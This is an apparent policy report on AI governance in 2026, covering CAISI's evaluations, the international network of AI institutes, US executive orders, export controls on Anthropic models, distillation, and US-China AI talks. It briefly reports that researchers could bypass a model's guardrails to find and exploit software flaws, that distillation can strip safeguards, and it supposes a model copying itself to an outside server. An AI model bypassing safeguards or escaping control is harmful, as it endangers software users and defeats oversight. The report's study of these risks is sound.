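CAISI's findings on safety are easier to dispute. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, including any filters the companies had added. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service, and acknowledged that testing that service might give different results.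 This approach is reasonable because anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters. But the results are better evidence about the risks of open-weight models than about whether Z.ai is careless. The biology test measured how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, and outsiders can't check it because the questions are private.

CAISI's measurements look professional, and none of this suggests that it rigged them, even though it has an interest in who is ahead. It used a prompt from Z.ai that improved the mathematics scores of that company's model, and it reproduced some of the developers' published results to check that it had set up their models properly. It also reported findings that were good for China. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, but a few months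 later CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack that tried to hijack it.

### The network

The institutes formed their international network in November 2024 with ten members (nine countries and the European Union). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the network still had the same members in July 2026.

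According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's standards plan of September 2026 gave a slightly different list, which included Germany and India but not the EU. India is not a member of the network, and Germany is represented only through the EU. OpenAI may have been listing countries with an institute of some kind. A body built on OpenAI's list would still need to admit India and decide whether the EU and its members should have separate seats.

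In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, so the US does not currently run the network that Lehane suggested as the basis for an American-led body. But the US has a lot of influence over the content of the network's work. The network's first guide to good practice, finished in Seoul in July 2026, built on existing publications, and UK AISI named a NIST document as the most important of them.

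The guide is for outside organizations that test AI models. It covers choosing tests, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping proper records. Members have published their own advice on related problems. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The network's next guides will focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

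The members have also tried testing together. At the network's founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a trial that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They mainly wanted to see whether different teams would get the same results from the same test.

Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in 2025 to test whether models' safeguards work outside English. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and category, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. A literal translation could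 also miss what made a request dangerous in a particular culture.

An institute in Washington could not easily have done this alone, because it takes people who know how a scam sounds in Telugu. The exercise required no confidential information, however, since anyone could download both models. Testing an unreleased model together takes more trust. The American and British institutes did so in late 2024 with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CAISI has a memorandum with its British counterpart on sharing research and tests.

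### China's safety bodies

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a loose coalition of universities and research institutes that has so far been more useful for representing Chinese experts abroad than for testing AI systems.

Other Chinese organizations do the testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, develops tests and standards. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, has published studies of dangerous abilities in frontier models. None of these groups has the legal power of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering many public chatbots in the country. Its reviews have mostly covered content, including political content, rather than biological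 weapons or loss of control.

CAICT would be the natural partner for a foreign institute that wants to compare test methods, but only the regulator could promise that Chinese companies would follow a rule. Lehane did not say which of the two he had in mind.

No Chinese participant appears in UK AISI's account of the network's meeting in Seoul. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT launched its own initiative to pool tests and expertise from organizations around the world, Tanner and colleagues reported. The network does similar work, so a country could soon have two such groups to choose from. The initiative also suggests that Chinese evaluators want foreign contacts. An American or British institute could test this with little effort by offering to run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model and compare results.

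### What "linking" could mean

Lehane's suggestion of linking CAISI with foreign institutes could refer to anything from a shared manual to a corps of inspectors.

| Form of link | State in December 2026 | What it would take to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Exists; the network's first guide appeared in July 2026 | Staff time, and permission to publish |
| Joint tests | Exist, mostly on openly available models | Computing budgets; companies' consent for unreleased models |
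| Mutual recognition of results | No arrangement across the network | Identical test conditions, and national rules that give a test legal weight |
| Incident channels | No announced channel across the network | Agreed severity levels, secure communications, and clearances for sensitive cases |
| Common standards | Voluntary guidance only | Adoption by each government, usually through new laws or regulations |
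| Inspection | Does not exist | A treaty or similar agreement, national laws admitting inspectors, and far more money |

Under mutual recognition, Japan, for example, would accept a British test of a new model instead of repeating it. Companies would like this because one set of tests is cheaper than ten. But results can depend on small choices in testing, so a model could pass in one country and fail in another. Chinese models' mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended prompt, and CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Recognition would also have little practical effect in the US while testing remains voluntary, because a foreign test would have no official requirement to satisfy.

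An incident channel would let one institute warn the others that, for example, a model had copied itself to an outside server. A short warning about what happened and which systems were affected needs no new law, and could also go to China. The technical details are harder to share. Australia, Britain, Canada and the US already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but the network's other members do not belong to it, so some would probably get less information than others. CAISI is also poorly suited to be a hub for secret material, because its official mandate is to lead unclassified tests.

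Common standards could come next. OpenAI's September plan for them was fairly modest, since the standards "would not be licenses" and each government would decide whether to put them into law. The EU might do so first, because its AI Office, which represents it on these matters, also enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The US would need Congress to act, or at least a president willing to make government contracts depend on compliance.

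Inspection would need everything the earlier steps need, plus data-center inspection tools that are still being developed. CAISI could not do this on its present budget. IFP argues that $15 million isn't enough even for CAISI's existing duties. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities and specialist staff, but CAISI+ would still be a domestic agency.

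### Could evaluators govern?

In the optimistic case, the network could influence AI policy without giving orders, because governments rarely agree on a rule before they agree on how to measure what it covers. A law can't limit a model's hacking ability if nobody knows how to test for it. Once the institutes have a reliable test, any government can adopt it, and companies that sell worldwide may follow the strictest version everywhere.

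The network would probably serve as the technical staff of a governing body rather than as the body itself. Institute scientists have no authority to bind their governments, and the network's work so far has not moved toward sanctions or votes. Since 2024, its focus has instead shifted from safety to measurement. Pushing the network into enforcement too early would also be risky. Companies share unreleased models with CAISI partly because it can't punish them for what it finds, and they might share less if it could. Legislation could compel them to share, but the institutes would then be regulators and would need the lawyers, appeals procedures and budgets that regulators have.

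CAISI's lack of neutrality is a bigger obstacle to including China. In February, NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's priorities as supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Every national institute serves its own government, but Beijing could hardly accept an office as referee when it has instructions to secure American dominance of the standards, especially one that reports informally to the White House. The assessment of GLM-5.2 also included Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which matter to a competitor but have no bearing on whether the model is safe.

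CAISI could take part in a neutral system without being its center. Each country could bring its own evaluators, as each sends its own scientists to other technical bodies, while a third party kept the hidden test questions and published the scores. Singapore is a plausible candidate for the third party, since it has already led a joint exercise and has good relations with Washington and Beijing. The US would still have much influence because it has most of the frontier models and some of the best testers, but its leadership would be weaker than in Bloomberg's account of Lehane's remarks. By August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* described a narrower arrangement in which the institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations" would share evaluations, which leaves China out.

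## The US government's position on global AI governance

The body Lehane described would need the US government to lead it. Trump administration officials have bluntly rejected global governance of AI and would rather gain influence abroad by exporting American technology. At home, the administration changed course in 2026 and began reviewing frontier models before release, and for part of June it cut off foreigners' access to two of them. It has shown much less interest in sharing that oversight with other countries.

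### The AI Action Plan and two speeches

The administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan contains more than 100 federal policy actions. About 16 concern diplomacy and security, including exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip export controls more strictly, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

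According to Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race*, the plan criticizes these bodies for "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct with cultural aims that clash with American values. It still recommends that the US use its position in them to argue for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". A US-led body of friendly countries would fit this plan reasonably well, but Chinese membership would fit it badly. However, the US and China already sit together in the UN organizations where the plan calls for the US to compete.

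Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sounded more hostile at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the UN's meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control in global governance of AI". In that version he was objecting to centralized control, which a loose network of institutes would not have. Some news reports instead quote him as saying "control and global governance", which would mean he was objecting to global governance of any kind.

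At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, and added that the administration had now said so many times. He argued that governance had to be local because countries have different needs, and that centralized control would slow the adoption of AI and could become a tool of tyranny. He also said that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition. OpenAI is one of those companies, so an official who holds this view has a reason to distrust its proposal.

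At the same summit, Altman suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Kratsios drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history and warned against treating AI like nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that the world had abandoned for decades.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, contrasts the plan with Kratsios's Security Council speech. The plan sought to counter China within international bodies, whereas Kratsios seemed determined to minimize the bodies themselves. These aims conflict because the US can't do much about Chinese influence in an organization it ignores.

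By June 2026 the State Department's position was somewhat milder. An official there opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Under this approach, governments could warn each other about an AI-assisted attack on banks, but probably could not agree on a test that every new model must pass.

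### Exports instead of governance

The administration's international AI policy consists largely of selling American technology to other countries. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a press release from New Delhi, describes "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Kratsios used "sovereignty" to mean that a country should own and use the best available technology for its own people, which in practice would mostly mean buying it from American companies.

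Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Tech*, set up the American AI Exports Program and told the Commerce Department to invite industry proposals for "full-stack" packages, which combine products such as chips, data centers and models. One stated purpose was to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. In New Delhi, Kratsios added loans and other financing from several US agencies, a new World Bank fund, volunteers to help developing countries install AI systems, and an initiative to include partner countries' companies in the packages.

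This could give the US considerable influence without a treaty. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the US. *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, states the main objection in its title. It points out that Chinese companies offer open models, which appeal to countries that want more control than a contract with an American provider gives them. A customer also has no say in how the US government tests a model or who may use it afterward.

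### The executive order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May, eight days after Lehane's briefing, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

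The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about hacking. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. One section deals with new models, and it gives developers three options:

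- They can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model".
- If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- They can help choose those partners, who would get the model early so they could protect critical infrastructure.

Developers may decline all of this. The section also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or permit system for new models. The 30-day period precedes the first release to outside partners, which may be well before the public launch.

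The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models are covered. The director has to consult other officials and bases the decision on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology could therefore not be covered.

The order does not mention CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) nevertheless says the government might build on CAISI's existing tests, because so much federal technical expertise is there.

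This complicates Lehane's plan to connect CAISI with foreign institutes. An intelligence agency, the NSA, now makes the main American decision about a frontier model, and foreign evaluators can't compare their methods with a test they aren't allowed to see. The US government could show the test to close allies, but the NSA is very unlikely to show it to Chinese evaluators.

### The testing framework

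The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, as reported in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

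The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have relied largely on memory. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published the document by 13 October.

Most public information about Trump's AI framework comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and even employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would take part, so no single office would be in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time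 to fix serious problems.

The framework excludes open models, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai that CAISI has tested. Chinese labs were unlikely to volunteer anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two advanced Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Washington can test a Chinese open model after its release, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to see one earlier. The need for that cooperation is probably the best practical argument for including China in a testing arrangement, and the framework does not address it.

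How the framework would treat US allies is also unclear. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Conner asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American and British institutes would need an exception to repeat their joint test of an unreleased Claude model.

The version of the framework that companies saw in August also had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) called this a significant gap that a breach at the model-sharing site Hugging Face had exposed. Coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" would be difficult if the US government had no reliable way to learn about them.

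### Cutting off Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as its restricted Mythos models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

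According to press reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a warning from another American company prompted the letter. The company had told senior officials that researchers knew how to bypass the models' safety guardrails. Someone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

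The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the approved users as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers, at the government's request, so it had direct experience of this kind of oversight.

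On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick said his office had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, however, that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy him.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information leave the country or reach a foreigner. Fable's users receive answers, but the model stays on the provider's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers also noted that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department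 already had that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The breadth of the letter's order should have worried allies most. Users in Britain and Canada lost access on the same terms as users in China, without notice, and their governments had no part in the decision. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the London defense institute RUSI connected the letter with the June order, under which US officials see the most capable models before any other partner and set the threshold in secret. A London bank that relied on Fable to find flaws in its software would want to know whether another letter could cut off its access.

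The episode also showed a limit to the sovereignty that Kratsios had promised in New Delhi. He had said of American data centers abroad, "They build it; it's yours." In June, a country that had bought one would have kept the building and chips but lost Anthropic's best models. According to Axios, allies were waiting that summer to see the testing framework, and its secrecy did little to reassure them. Altman's July op-ed addressed the loss of access that allies had just experienced by offering models to those who follow common rules.

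An article in War on the Rocks, an American national security publication, argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes governments and companies toward Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. It calls for the kind of formal licensing body that the order was written to avoid. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the US already has a licensing system in practice because export controls now back the "voluntary" framework. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, although it rests heavily on one order that lasted 18 days. If Washington adopted a formal system with published criteria, it could offer that system to other countries as a common standard, which it can't do with a secret letter.

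### Chips and Chinese membership

The older export controls cover hardware, particularly advanced AI chips. The Trump administration has kept up pressure on China while relaxing some rules for other countries. It stopped enforcing the Biden-era three-tier system, on which Lehane based his 2025 proposals. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as a favor to countries like India that the system had put in the second tier.

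Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips in other countries without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Regulating the chips appears to spare the department some of the legal trouble it had with Fable, since nobody disputes that a chip can be an export.

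According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these chips entirely. Some members of Congress wanted stricter controls, and in early December they were considering including them in the annual defense bill. But they were looking for Trump's approval first, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (Washington Sun, 2026).

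These controls could help bring China into an agreement. Altman's Senate testimony and Belfield's proposal both rely on other countries' need for chips. If losing rented chips would double Moonshot's development time, China would gain a lot from getting them back. A looser policy would leave Washington with less to offer.

Beijing objects to the controls on principle. At the same Security Council meeting in September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called on countries to reject "erecting high fences around a small yard", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Ma was referring to the Biden administration's description of its technology controls. He also warned against stretching the concept of national security too far. A government with that view is unlikely to join a body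 whose leader is restricting its companies, especially if the body's inspectors would report how many chips those companies have. A chip registry might require China to declare chips it had obtained in violation of American law, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish the owners.

Both arguments could be right, because leverage depends on a willingness to bargain. The controls would help produce an agreement if the US offered to relax some of them in return for inspections and China believed the offer. The Action Plan presents stricter enforcement as a way to keep the American lead, which gives Beijing little reason to expect such an offer. The leverage also probably won't last, because each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy chips made at home. Congress could weaken it further by writing controls into law, because a president can't easily trade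 away controls that only Congress can repeal.

### Has the White House softened?

The US government's position on domestic oversight has clearly changed. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new testing agreements with companies as a sharp change from an approach that had put speed and competition with China ahead of guardrails. A year earlier, few people would have expected this administration to ask for early access to frontier models, let alone block one.

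The evidence on international cooperation is weaker. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a safety protocol with China, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal of any international AI governance. The State Department's willingness to coordinate on real-world harms is another small sign of openness, and it might extend to sharing warnings and comparing test methods. Lehane's network could start with those and leave binding standards for later.

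However, the same State Department official still opposed global standards. The administration then wrote its testing framework in secret, without deciding whether even allies could take part, and in November it tightened the restrictions on China. A narrow agreement with Beijing is still possible, since Washington negotiated arms control with Moscow while restricting Moscow's access to Western technology. But this record suggests that an agreement would more likely begin as a deal between the two governments than as a new global institution.

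## Talks between the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first talks specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024. By early December 2026 their governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the Americans, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not signed an AI safety treaty or agreed to inspections, and they had said very little about how the warnings would work.

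### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the Geneva talks. When their officials met on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

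The US wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI and would not negotiate its chip controls at the talks, because it treated them as a separate national security policy. China considered the controls part of the subject. Two years later, neither government had changed its position much.

Biden and Xi did agree on one principle, that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They affirmed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The promise required little of them, since neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. It is also practically impossible to verify, because an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is still formally in control, and no inspector could tell how carefully the officer had thought about it. But it put both presidents on record, which gave later negotiators a starting point.

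Little happened for the next year and a half. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the result as a trade deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

### Did Trump and Xi sign an AI pact in Beijing?

The two presidents' summit on 14 and 15 May 2026 closed without a signed AI framework, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, which cited Bloomberg. Officials were considering regular talks on AI risk, but had no schedule or working group. Some websites wrongly reported that the presidents had signed an AI safety pact.

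The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit does not mention AI, though it gives the number of American beef plants whose export listings China had renewed. According to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026), when reporters asked the Chinese government whether it had made concrete progress on AI, it gave only a general answer in favor of open, inclusive and beneficial development.

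Both governments left out awkward subjects, so an omission from one of these texts would not prove much by itself. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the American text omitted Taiwan, which the Chinese called the most important issue, and that the Chinese texts omitted rare earths. But it's hard to see why both governments would hide a signed agreement on AI safety, especially as Trump was happy to talk about the subject on the flight home.

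Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and had "talked about possibly working together" on them. No such standard existed, at least publicly. Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries would start discussing best practices and guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Most plausibly, the presidents discussed AI in general terms and left the rest to their officials, and Trump's remarks made this sound more settled than it was.

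### Mythos and China's fear of being left exposed

Anthropic's Mythos model gave Beijing a more practical reason to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on the summit, that Chinese officials at first treated the model as American hype or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Later, according to Lee, they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, crisis communication and preventing cyberattacks from escalating.

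The American repair effort gives China some protection. When Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in widely used open-source software, the fix is public and Chinese companies can install it. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install it is at greater risk than before. Software that only Chinese organizations use may not get checked at all.

Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggests in the same collection that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. An American company could check Chinese software and hand over a list of flaws without giving Chinese companies the model. But Chinese operators would have to show the company their code, and they would wonder whether US intelligence had kept the most useful flaws for itself. American officials would worry that they were strengthening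 networks they might one day want to attack.

Lee also warns against treating Beijing as simply cautious. The government sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to pursue rules and faster deployment at the same time. Washington has been taking a similar approach.

### The distillation dispute

The main American complaint is that Chinese developers copy the abilities of US models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the replies, and adjusts its own model until it finds those replies more likely. In the simplest version, training minimizes

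L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is the next piece of the strong model's answer, and p is the probability that the developer's own model gives to that piece. The developer never needs the strong model's weights. It can be very expensive to find a good solution to a hard programming problem, but it is much cheaper to train a model to imitate one, particularly if the answer includes the working.

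AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

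Those figures come from an interested party, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. If they are right, the effort was serious, but it probably couldn't explain the Chinese models' abilities by itself. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 16 billion tokens, split between three companies. That is about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Good examples of reasoning or programming are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from.

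American officials have at least two reasons to care about distillation. It partly defeats the export controls, since it gives a Chinese lab some of the benefit of chips the lab can't buy. It may also copy a model's skills without its safeguards, because a developer can discard the answers in which the model refused to help. Chinese developers can reply that American labs trained models on books and websites without asking the authors, and that buying answers is not the same as stealing a file. That reply is weaker when the buyer used a false identity to get around a ban on Chinese customers.

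A ban on distillation would be difficult to enforce. Questions from a lab that is distilling a model can look like those from any busy software company, and the lab can spread them across thousands of accounts or buy access from a reseller. Chinese labs would be very reluctant to show inspectors where their training data came from. Talks on safety can go ahead without a solution, but Triolo's umbrella might have to wait for one, because giving Chinese defenders direct access to the best American models would also give Chinese developers a supply of answers to train on.

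### Keeping dangerous models from everyone else

Both governments would prefer to keep powerful AI from terrorists and criminals, and neither has to stop competing with the other to do so. This makes Bessent's goal the most promising basis for an agreement, but it would require more change from Chinese labs than from American ones. The leading American labs mostly keep their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, block users and, as with Mythos, limit access. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a criminal can download one and remove its safeguards.

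An agreement to keep dangerous models from non-state groups could require Chinese labs to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models while requiring little new from American companies. Beijing would probably see that as an attack on the main way its companies win foreign users. The trade would be fairer if Washington offered something in return, such as early warning of the flaws that American models find. American open-weight developers would also object to the rule.

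### September: a dialogue and a warning channel

*A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported on 17 September that each country saw the other as the problem. That weekend, Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington and focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

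Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, the day the summit opened. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quoted a Bloomberg report. That doesn't seem to have been China's position, since Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control at the White House that day, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

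Late the next evening the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". This went further than Trump had suggested. China's State Council confirmed both on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except for the technology's name. The White House said the countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's English text uses "AI" throughout.

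The timing explains some of the contradictory reports about this summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, and the White House published its announcement later that day. Even then, the two governments had only issued matching announcements, in which they promised to talk and to set up a channel but accepted no limit on what either country may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

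Reporters compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both sides in the Cold War knew what kind of emergency the hotline was for, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

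Suppose an American company's AI model breaks into outside computers, including some in China. The company has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide whether to admit to Beijing that an American model was responsible, before they know the extent of the damage. If they wait until they are certain, the warning may come too late to help, but China may treat an earlier warning as cover for a deliberate attack.

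China's record with crisis channels is not encouraging either. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. A channel is of little use if one side ignores it during a crisis, so Kelly and colleagues are right that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI emergency. Regular test messages about minor incidents would be an easy way to start and would show each side what the other considers serious.

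### Shenzhen, and what has happened since

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the US announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

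Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. Xi had promoted cooperation on AI the day before (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), whereas Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

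Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Six months after talk of "standard guardrails" in May, he had still not named a specific guardrail.

In an interview with CNBC the next day, Bessent described an agreement on military AI in three ways that differ in meaning. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

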